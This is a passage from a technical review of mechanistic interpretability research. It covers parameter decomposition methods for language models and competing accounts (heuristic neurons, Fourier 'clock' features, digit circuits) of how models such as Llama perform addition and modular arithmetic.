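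Parameter decomposition methods choose between such divisions mainly by favoring those in which the network needs fewer pieces for each input.

### From toy networks to rank-one pieces

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, trains its components with three losses. The first makes the components add up to the original weights. The second trains a few components to reproduce the network's output on each input. The method selects these by using gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output and keeping only those with the largest effects. The third loss penalises components that use more directions or layers than necessary.

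Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network had to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, so it could not use a separate neuron for each function. The method still found one component per function. A learned division of the weights can therefore recover mechanisms that don't match individual neurons, at least in a toy network. But each component takes as much memory as the entire network, which makes the method impractical for language models.

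Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed stochastic parameter decomposition. It replaces the large components with subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. It trains an auxiliary function to predict which subcomponents the model needs for a given input, and tests the predictions by scaling down the others by random amounts.

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted this method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In a two-layer model trained to find an earlier copy of a token and repeat what came after it, they recovered the expected two-step attention circuit. They then decomposed GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Removing one or two of the directions they found in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect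 on unrelated examples.

Training on so few sentences is risky because it doesn't constrain how a subcomponent behaves on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) showed this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, using a 12-layer model and the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". When they trained on only these prompts, the subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them heavily disrupted the model's predictions on ordinary text.

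### Adversarial parameter decomposition

The version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026 was the first to decompose a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition.

For every token position, a separate transformer reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent in full, and a value of 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference. The method tests these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask:

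$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

If the importance is 1, the mask is always 1. If the importance is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, depending on $r_c$. Δ always has an importance of 0, so its mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The model should make nearly the same predictions whatever the values of *r*.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the easier test, even though removing either one alone shifts the output. A decomposition with a separate subcomponent for every training example would also pass the easier test, although it would be just a lookup table of the model's answers. Under the stricter test, the subcomponents for other examples may be left partly on,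 which would spoil the output.

Testing every combination of masks is impossible, so the method tries some random values of *r* and some adversarial ones, which an optimiser finds by repeatedly adjusting *r* to make the predictions worse. It measures the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The complete training loss has five terms.

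| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the predictions under the worst masks the optimiser finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the predictions under random masks |
| Importance minimality | the total causal importance at each position |
| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that a large share of positions need |
| Delta penalty | the size of Δ |

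The importance term adds up $|g_c|^p$, and *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the sum comes closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. The frequency term is there because two unrelated pieces can merge into one. If both write along *U*, for instance, then

$$U V_1^\top + U V_2^\top = U (V_1+V_2)^\top$$

The result still has rank one, and if the two pieces are rarely needed together, the importance term does not favour separating them. The frequency term does, because its penalty is larger for one subcomponent needed half the time than for two each needed a quarter of the time.

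### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on general text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP blocks. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, 9,972 remained live, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At each position, the model needed about 205 of these, or 2.1%.

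The decomposition does more than list the model's neurons. The model has 12,288 neurons, which divide its MLP matrices into 24,576 pieces, more than twice the number of live subcomponents in the MLP and attention matrices combined. Either many subcomponents combine several neurons, or the decomposition treats most neurons as dispensable.

The second possibility is a real concern because the decomposition loses much of what the model has learned. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the masked model with earlier stages of the original model's training. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The figure was 27% with random masks and 82% with every subcomponent fully on. They point out that a sparse autoencoder replacing one layer of GPT-4 recovered only 10%, although comparing different models this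 way is rough.

The adversarial results depend on how long the optimiser searches.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential to the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness should not be expected. Circuits in superposition interfere with one another slightly, and this noise normally cancels out, but an optimiser could remove all the noise in one direction so that the rest no longer cancels. They have no fully satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough, so the figures in the table cannot yet be judged a pass or a fail.

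Bushnaq and colleagues found no clear advantage for their method over transcoders when they compared the two on matched objectives, though their method held up better on objectives other than the one it was trained on. When they replaced all four MLP blocks at once, their method predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But for that comparison they had trained their subcomponents to preserve the model's final predictions, and the transcoders to reproduce each block's output.

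More distinctively, the method seems to avoid the splitting that can affect dictionaries. When the researchers made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in line with the size of the dictionary. The masks explain the difference. If a mechanism occupies a plane, many narrow subcomponents pointing in different directions within it would overlap, so switching on the supposedly unimportant ones would distort the output.

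### Crude rules among the subcomponents

To see how subcomponents work together, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown." The model gives this word a probability of 0.586 after "lost". One path carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to the next position, and another responds to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. One subcomponent that carries the gender information responds to scientific text as well as to female names and words about women, so not every part of these paths has a single clear meaning.

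Six subcomponents were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895 when everything else was off, but adversarial masks on the remaining subcomponents reduced it to less than 0.0005. When the researchers included adversarial masks in their search for the relevant parts, they kept 150 subcomponents instead of six. The six can produce the right word, but they do not suppress the other predictions that the rest of the model would make.

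This matters for the heuristic neurons too, because the faithfulness scores that Nikankin and colleagues reported come from a single pattern of ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues expect circuits found without adversarial tests to leave out much of the computation. If they are right, the 200 neurons per layer may be enough to make the model favour the correct answer but still be only part of the computation that produces it.

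In the other main example, the closing bracket in "< u , v >", the researchers found 158 subcomponents, many of which respond to overlapping classes of brackets and other delimiters. Removing two of those in the MLP blocks reduced the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it still seemed to detect that something was open.

Some of the rules are crude. In the second layer, one pair of attention subcomponents detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is" or "seems", but it often responds when the "it" belongs to an earlier, unrelated sentence. A second pair detects "there is" and "here are", but also covers many of the same cases as the first. These pattern detectors overlap and make errors, much like heuristic neurons, even though the method that found them did not have to use neurons as its units. This is some evidence that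 crude rules are not only a product of analyzing neurons. However, the evidence comes from grammar in a very small model, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better model would have better detectors.

Their diagrams also don't show how subcomponents combine at the neurons, which is an important part of the calculation. A subcomponent of an MLP block's first matrix can write to many neurons, and each neuron applies its nonlinearity to the total it receives from all the subcomponents, so one subcomponent's effect can depend on which others are active. The diagrams summarise each such effect as a single number for one prompt. A full explanation would still have to include the neurons, even with the weights divided differently.

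### How far the pieces depend on the method

Training the same decomposition twice from different random starting points gives only partly matching subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the average similarity between the best matches was 0.48 for the vectors that write and 0.51 for those that read, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because if a mechanism needs a whole plane, any two suitable directions will do, as in the example of the two-by-two matrix. But slight drift away from the original mechanism and incomplete training can also cause mismatches.

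Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a method that needs less compute because it divides only the weights needed for chosen inputs and puts everything else into Δ. Unlike the earlier attempts with isolated prompts, it also trains on general text, to stop the subcomponents from interfering elsewhere. Separate runs on the two Python prompts agreed closely, but the number of subcomponents depended heavily on the choice of inputs. The method found 77 in the four-layer model, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition, partly because subcomponents that always work together on the chosen inputs can merge.

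They also ran an unusually direct test of what a subcomponent contributes. In the 12-layer model, they swapped the directions written to by subcomponents specific to each of two prompts, leaving the directions those subcomponents read unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most other predictions barely changed. As in the feature swap in Haiku, the labels predicted which wrong answer would appear. The researchers tried only two pairs of subcomponents, on a short memorised phrase.

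Redundancy is harder to handle because when several mechanisms support the same answer, a decomposition that uses as few pieces as possible may keep one and discard the others. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this with a toy model that could copy a number through either of two attention layers, where their method missed many of the subcomponents involved. A bag of heuristics would pose the same problem, since several heuristics can support the same answer.

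### Tying weight pieces to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed a way to scale up in September 2026. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, pairs every weight piece with a feature of the model's activations, much like a sparse autoencoder feature. The piece is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. For a matrix with input *x*, the reconstructed output is

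$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c, \qquad g_c \in \{0,1\}$$

The method trains the features to reconstruct the activations and the pieces to reconstruct the matrix's output, so it does not have to work back from the model's final predictions.

The researchers tested one matrix in each of three models, including the output matrix of an attention block in Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model judge four passages that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For Qwen, the judge was right 57% of the time with the new method and 22% with adversarial decomposition. Removing selected pieces also affected the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces with the new method, compared with 0.9 times with adversarial decomposition.

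These results show that the new pieces are easier to interpret and edit, but they don't show that the pieces are closer to the model's own mechanisms. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Those requirements were the main reason to trust weight pieces over transcoder features. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula, and a transcoder trained this way scored 60% on the Qwen test. The poor result for adversarial decomposition may partly reflect its settings, since Bushnaq and colleagues say it needs careful tuning for each model.

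### What a weight decomposition of arithmetic might find

No one appears to have published a parameter decomposition of a network that does arithmetic, so it seems no one has directly tested whether learned subcomponents match heuristic neurons. The Qwen test doesn't help, because attention output matrices contain no MLP neurons. The largest model that Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed has 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about a hundredth the size of Llama3-8B.

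The closest evidence comes from studies of modular addition that analysed the weights without learning a division of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a network with 512 neurons, each of whose input and output weights follow a wave of a single frequency. The output wave's phase (its starting angle) is twice that of the input wave. This is what adding angles requires, because multiplying two waves with phase φ gives a wave for the sum with phase 2φ:

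$$\cos(wa+\varphi)\cos(wb+\varphi) = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi) + \tfrac12\cos(w(a-b))$$

In this network, the neuron-by-neuron division is already orderly.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) instead applied singular value decomposition to the output matrix of a recurrent network trained on the same kind of task. This procedure splits a matrix into rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, and each of the resulting vectors matched one frequency. The weights of at least one network that adds can therefore be divided neatly by frequency. But the procedure doesn't depend on which pieces each input needs, so a learned division might differ.

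The training losses suggest that whether training divides the weights by neuron would depend on how many neurons fire for each answer. In the earlier example, ten neurons each fire for one last digit and write to a single plane. Dividing the output matrix by neuron requires only one piece for each answer. Dividing it along the two axes of the plane gives two pieces instead of ten, but most answers need both, so training would favour the neurons. If each neuron instead fired for half of the digits, every answer would need five neuron pieces but still at most two for the plane, and training could favour the axes. Heuristic neurons seem closer to the second case, because many of them fire for any given answer.

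Even then, the result need not be geometric. The 512 neurons in the modular addition network cover 11 frequencies, and there are 23 possible answers. If the 11 waves are equally strong, they add up to a score of 11 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other. Dividing the output matrix by frequency would give 22 pieces, a sine and a cosine for each wave, and all of them would matter for nearly every sum. Dividing it by answer would give 23 pieces, but only roughly one would matter for each sum, since removing the pieces for wrong answers would change their low scores only slightly. A method that minimises the number of active pieces could therefore describe a network that adds angles as a list of 23 answers. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that using fewer weights on each input is only a proxy for a simpler computation.

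## Whether the neurons and the geometry are one mechanism

Heuristic neurons and Fourier features could be rival accounts of how language models add, or one mechanism described at two levels. If they are one mechanism, the neurons that do the adding should write to the planes in which the sum appears as an angle. Feucht and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of the main model in the heuristics study.

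### Finding the subspace that holds the answer

The researchers gave the model four tasks. In one, it had to add two numbers from 1 to 100. In the others, it had to name a month, a weekday or an hour, as in "What month is six months after August?" To find where the answer appears, they used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the residual stream carry a chosen piece of information.

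Suppose the model is processing an original prompt *o*, and another prompt *c* has a different answer. The method takes *k* perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of a matrix *R*, and replaces only the part of the original vector that lies along them:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

If these directions carry the answer, the model should now give the answer to *c*. Training adjusts *R*, but not the model, to make this happen as often as possible. The researchers then measured the success rate on 512 held-out pairs of prompts.

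For addition, swapping 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions immediately after the MLP block in layer 18 transferred the answer in 96.6% of test pairs. In the other three tasks, the researchers could swap either input separately just before that block, with a success rate above 93%. These swaps worked much less well after the block, where the success rate for the starting month, for example, was about 80 percentage points lower. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in the layer 18 block.

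A separate study supports the same location. Naganna and colleagues trained linear probes to read the answer from Llama-3-8B, and their accuracy first exceeded 50% at layer 19, whether the problem was in symbols, words or code.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that write to the answer subspace. For each neuron in the layer 18 block, they measured how much of its output vector $v_n$ lies inside the subspace:

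$$\omega_n = \frac{\|R^\top v_n\|}{\|v_n\|}$$

A vector entirely inside the subspace scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.06. Most neurons had low scores. The researchers chose a cutoff of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. The same cutoff gave smaller sets for the month, weekday and hour tasks. All the neurons in these sets were among the 28, except one from the hour task.

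A score of 0.4 is far above chance, but 84% of a vector's squared length can still lie outside the subspace, so some of the 28 may also do other things. The more important test is how accurate the model is without them. The table gives the results as percentages. For the last three tasks, it covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | The 28 set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
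|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.0 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 16.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 20.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 14.6 |

These 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition. Like the ablations by Nikankin and colleagues, this ablation shows that a small set of neurons matters. But here the researchers selected the neurons only by where they write, not by their activations or individual effects on accuracy, so the ablation is a fairly independent check. It left every other layer intact, and the model still got 24.1% of sums right without the 28 neurons, compared with about 0.5% for guessing, so some of the addition must happen elsewhere.

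### One plane for each period

Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's average activation against the sum and found that it rose and fell at regular intervals, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They had also trained probes to find the directions that give the sine and cosine of the sum for each period from 2 to 150. These two directions define a plane for each period, and each neuron's output vector lay closest to the plane for its own period.

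Part of this match may come from the method. The probes read the angle from a stream to which the 28 neurons have just added their outputs, so a strongly periodic neuron will tend to pull the probe for its period towards its own output vector. Grouping the neurons by the similarity of their output vectors avoids this problem, because it does not use the probes or the activations. This gave the same clusters, and vectors in different clusters were perpendicular to each other.

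This is close to the imagined case of ten last-digit neurons that all write to one plane. Listing the 28 neurons separately takes 28 rules and 28 output vectors. The geometric description takes one rule, which is to write the angle of the sum at each period, and 11 directions, two for each period except 2, where odd and even are opposite ends of a single line. It therefore reduces the number of rules much more than the number of directions.

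The shorter description also has to hold up under interventions, and the evidence for that is mixed. Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's answers by changing these angles, but they had to make the circles ten times as large as normal, and the effect varied between prompts. For example, steering largely failed for "three months after January" but worked for most target months with "seven months after January". They suggest that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

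The two neurons with period 2 are an example of what the shorter periods contribute. Without these two neurons, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. One is active when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other only when both numbers are even. Their output vectors are almost identical within the answer subspace, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so the two push the output in opposite directions. The second neuron is a heuristic because its rule misses the even sums made by two odd numbers.

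### Five crude neurons and one angle

An idealised example, using invented neurons rather than Llama's, shows how such rules can add up to an exact angle. For 18 + 4 at period 5, the answer, 22, leaves remainder 2. Each remainder is 72 degrees further round the circle than the last, so the correct angle is 144 degrees.

Suppose five neurons each prefer one remainder from 0 to 4. If the answer's remainder is *d* steps round the circle from the one a neuron prefers, the neuron's activation is

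$$h = \max(0,\ \cos(72^\circ \times d))$$

Each neuron's output vector has length 1 and points at the angle of its preferred remainder.

| Preferred remainder | Steps from 2 | Activation | Direction of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 72° |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 144° |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 216° |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 288° |

The outputs for remainders 1 and 3 have equal and opposite components perpendicular to the correct direction, 144 degrees, so those components cancel. Each output also adds about 0.1 along the correct direction. The total is a vector at exactly 144 degrees with length 1.19.

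Removing the neuron for remainder 2 leaves the angle at 144 degrees but reduces the length to 0.19, so the signal is much weaker. Removing the neuron for remainder 1 shifts the angle by 15 degrees, but it is still much closer to remainder 2's angle than to any other remainder's angle.

Anyone who studied these neurons one at a time would label them as modulo heuristics. Removing the neuron for remainder 2 seriously impairs performance on sums with that remainder, slightly impairs it on sums with remainder 1 or 3, and doesn't affect the rest. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ablations. These results support the labels, but they can't show whether the neurons act as separate rules or compute an angle together.

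Removing one neuron could show whether the five output vectors are perpendicular or share a plane. If they were perpendicular and each raised the score of only one remainder, removing the neuron for remainder 2 would leave remainders 1 and 3 tied for first place with 0.31 each, and remainder 2 with nothing. If they share a plane, the weak outputs of the neurons for remainders 1 and 3 would still combine to favour remainder 2, with a score of 0.19 against 0.06 for each neighbour. Feucht and colleagues removed all 28 neurons together, and the two parity neurons together, but neither experiment tests this.

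The researchers plotted the real neurons' outputs for "four hours after 18:00". For periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the outputs in each plane added up to a vector pointing in roughly the right direction for 22. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive. Llama has six period-5 neurons rather than five, and their gating allows negative activations, so a single neuron can push in two opposite directions. When the researchers varied the starting hour and kept the offset fixed, the combined vector for period 5 rotated as the sum changed.

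### How neurons come to respond to the sum

The five-neuron example starts with neurons that already respond to the sum, but layer 18 receives two separate numbers. Llama's gated neurons could combine these numbers by multiplying their gate and up readings.

Feucht and colleagues call a neuron split if its gate and up vectors read mainly from different inputs. By this criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons are split in the hours task. In that task, one neuron's gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. Multiplying two waves gives a wave for the sum, which the Clock method needs, and a wave for the difference, which other neurons would have to cancel.

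The remaining neurons are mixed, meaning their gate and up vectors do not divide the two inputs in this way. In plain addition, all 28 are mixed. Multiplying two mixed readings can still produce a wave for the sum, but it also produces terms that depend on only one of the numbers. The researchers note that the two numbers are harder to separate in plain addition even before layer 18. Swapping either number alone succeeded in only about 60% of cases. So the clearest example of a neuron multiplying two inputs comes from clock times, and it is less certain how the neurons produce the right angle in "18 + 4 =".

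*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) works out this step in more detail for small networks without gates. It studies one-layer transformers that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method, which averages the positions of the two numbers on a circle. The average points at half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double that angle. In the earlier example of 27 + 48 on the period-10 clock, the average pointed to 270 degrees, and doubling this gives 540 degrees, which is the same as the correct 180.

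Each neuron in these networks has a phase φ, which sets the direction that activates it most. The phase of its output wave is 2φ. If many neurons have phases spread evenly round the circle, their total approximates an integral (leaving out a factor that depends on the difference between *a* and *b*):

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

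The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Yip and colleagues compare adding up the neurons' contributions to estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, which alone gives little information about the whole area. In the main network they studied, the total differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%.

They also used this interpretation to prove limits on the error for every possible input without checking the inputs one by one. These limits were much looser, at 48% to 70%, which they attribute to an incomplete understanding of how the network spaces its rectangles. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the neurons' input and output frequencies matched throughout in 100 of them. In those 100 networks, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

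One of their results shows that the form of the answer can be misleading evidence of the method. The Clock formula fitted the main network's scores better than the Pizza formula did ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86), although the network's neurons were mainly carrying out the Pizza method. Each neuron also had a weaker second wave, usually at twice the main frequency, which made up for the Pizza method's weakness when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark relied partly on the form of the answer, a helix for the sum, when they concluded that language models use the Clock.

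### Why crude neurons can give exact answers

Mathematical work on small networks explains why inaccurate neurons can be exact as a group. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* replaces ReLU with squaring to simplify the analysis. In that version, a neuron with frequency *w* and phase φ contributes to the score of answer *c* in proportion to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big]$$

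The first term in the square brackets raises the score of the correct answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, so they raise the scores of different wrong answers in different neurons and cancel out when the phases are evenly spread. If every frequency is equally represented, the combined score has a peak at *a* + *b* and two false peaks, half as high, at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the correct peak is at 11 and the false ones are at 6 and 16. The network still answers correctly because the correct peak is higher or, when *a* and *b* are equal, all three peaks coincide.

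The exact shape of each neuron's response matters little. When the researchers replaced ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value or the square, the network still answered every sum correctly. But replacing ReLU with a function that has no even part, such as the cube, reduced accuracy to about 4%.

Two other papers show that individual neurons need very little precision. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that even with random phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of ReLU neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) similarly proves that a large enough idealised network adds perfectly even when its weights follow square waves, so that each input number gives a neuron only one of two values.

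A neuron's responses can also look more irregular than they are because its circle puts the numbers in an unfamiliar order. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes neurons that respond to "approximate cosets", groups of numbers that are close together on a circle built by counting in fixed steps. For example, suppose a network adds modulo 23 and one of its neurons has frequency 9 and responds most to 0. Its next strongest responses will be to 5 and 18, then to 10 and 13, because these are the numbers nearest to 0 on a circle that counts in fives.

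Finding crude neurons is therefore not evidence for or against an algorithm in the network. Training a small network only on modular addition strongly favors clean waves, which may not be true of training a language model. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), small models trained on modular arithmetic kept 94% to 100% of their accuracy when researchers reduced the MLP activations to their average and five Fourier components. In Llama's layer 18, the fit to the geometry is good but less complete.

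### Neurons the geometry doesn't yet cover

The evidence for a single mechanism comes from one layer, one operation and one language model. Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons are equivalent in number to less than 1% of the 3,200 in the heuristics study's addition circuit, which spans 16 layers and is one of four such circuits. Their results also may not apply to subtraction. For each digit position, Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 most sensitive neurons per layer in addition with those in subtraction, and found an average overlap of only 9% to 20%.

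Choosing neurons by whether they write to the answer subspace also favours the geometric account. An indirect heuristic that passes information about one number to a later layer might not write to that subspace, so this method could miss it. Feucht and colleagues think they may also have missed neurons with long periods. When they kept only the 28 selected neurons in layer 18, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, for which longer periods would be most useful.

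The most familiar heuristic neurons are in later layers. The neuron for subtraction answers between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, and the one for sums in the 250s is in layer 31. Neither looks like a simple wave. If the subtraction neuron followed only a wave of period 100, it would also be active for answers from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. A neuron for answers divisible by 8 is also hard to explain with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

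These neurons may belong to a later stage. Layer 18 could write the angles of the sum, and later neurons could combine several angles to recognise a particular range and raise the scores of the matching tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a similar split between stages for GPT-J. If this is right, the later neurons would still be real detectors, but they would detect an answer that other neurons had already computed. The geometry and the heuristics would then describe partly successive steps and partly the same step at two levels. This is a conjecture, because Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns the sum into its final output.

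Naganna and colleagues' counts suggest that waves could explain many of the neurons. Among the neurons that symbolic addition shares with word problems and code in Llama-3-8B, 808 matched a digit pattern in the answer, 596 a remainder and 387 a range, with some neurons in more than one group. A wave of period 10 would match many of the remainder and last-digit labels. The ranges are harder to explain without combining several waves.

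It is also unclear how many other models have these circles. Fu and colleagues trained models on addition from scratch and found that the way numbers were split into tokens determined whether Fourier structure emerged. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to calculate each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which encourages it to represent numbers on circles.

### Digit circuits as another common description

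The digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues proposed are another way to unify the heuristics, and they partly match the clusters in layer 18. Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit of the answer, so neurons with those periods would all belong to a units circuit.

The two descriptions differ on the tens digit. No wave in layer 18 follows the tens digit alone. The period-100 clock moves 3.6 degrees from 38 to 39 and another 3.6 degrees from 39 to 40, although only the second step changes the tens digit.

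The evidence connecting heuristics to digit circuits is exploratory. Baeumel and colleagues examined only the 20 highest-ranked neurons in each circuit in each of ten layers. They had assigned neurons to a circuit for distinguishing between digits at a given position, so the highest-ranked neurons in the units circuit would be expected to show patterns in the last digit.

Their experiment with carries is more informative, because the two accounts predict different answers. Suppose the neurons for the units digit in 347 + 231 = 578 receive their activations from 347 + 415 = 762. If the model combines a last digit with an estimate of the total, as the clock picture suggests, the new answer should be 582, the number nearest to 578 that ends in 2. If it treats each digit separately, the answer should be 572. In the experiment, answers that changed only the units digit gained the most probability.

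This result favours separate digits, but the test has two weaknesses. The swap covered many neurons in several layers, chosen for their sensitivity to a digit rather than for their period. Some neurons may also have already used the original last digit before the swap. Repeating the swap with only the short-period neurons in layer 18 would better compare the two accounts.

### A circle that the model does not add with

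Geometry can also suggest the wrong mechanism. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, with December next to January, but Llama does not seem to answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six places around it. Feucht and colleagues found the circle throughout the layers at the position of the word "August". At the final position, where the model combines the month and the number, the answer is present after layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25.

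This alone doesn't prove that the model ignores the circle, because the researchers searched only the five directions with the most variation and could have missed a weaker one. Their patching experiments give better evidence. They took the answer subspace from a month question and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt. With "six months after August", the model should then produce 14 if it had added 6 and 8, or some version of February if it had moved round a circle of months. It produced the plain sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. In the reverse experiment, inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question usually made the model answer "February".

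The model's mistakes are further evidence for this. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it had to count past December. On a circle, counting four months from November should be no harder than counting four months from January. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, patching still revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. For example, given "twenty months after October", it had computed 30 but failed to convert this to June.

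The circles that matter in layer 18 have periods based on 10, even when the question is about months. The account is less consistent for weekdays. To make sense of the results, Feucht and colleagues had to count Monday as 5 in the patching experiments but Saturday as 0 when they changed the angles directly. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although removing the 28 neurons clearly makes its answers worse.

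## Whether learned features differ from neurons

The geometric account describes a group of neurons more briefly but still refers to the neurons. Dictionary learning goes further by replacing neurons with new units. If most of those units turned out to be copies of neurons, the description of heuristic neurons would change little.

### Measuring neurons in the right place

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because circuits made of neurons seemed too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues traced much of this impression to how earlier studies had measured neurons. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should, for example, prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank components by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each component affects the choice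 of verb. They then kept the highest-ranked components, replaced the rest with their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which are not a privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block, they needed about 100 times fewer components for the same quality. This left a smaller gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features, which they closed by changing the attribution method. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, and it can be noisy in deep networks. The replacement, called RelP, holds each nonlinear factor at the value it has on the current prompt, so one gradient calculation is enough. It also corrects for double counting in gated neurons. If a neuron multiplies two readings, *p* and *q*,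 the standard calculation of reading times gradient gives

$$p\,\frac{\partial (pq)}{\partial p} + q\,\frac{\partial (pq)}{\partial q} = 2pq$$

which is twice the neuron's activation, so RelP halves it.

With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, with a neuron counted separately at each word where it matters. Neurons also performed about as well as sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. This removes one argument for preferring these features to neurons, at least for a simple grammatical task. It does not show that the two kinds of circuit contain the same units, since different decompositions could be equally compact.

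Language models are not normally trained to keep their neurons sparse, so it is unclear why circuits should be this small. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed subject-verb agreement through training and found a common trend towards sparser use of neurons across training runs, but does not explain it.

### From Dallas to Austin in neurons

Lindsey and colleagues used dictionary features to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-step inference from Dallas to Texas and then to the state's capital, Austin. Arora and colleagues later did the same with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" After excluding 12 neurons that were active on every task, they used attribution to find a circuit of 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these by hand because their descriptions were especially meaningful. The 23 fell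 into six groups that matched the groups of features in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

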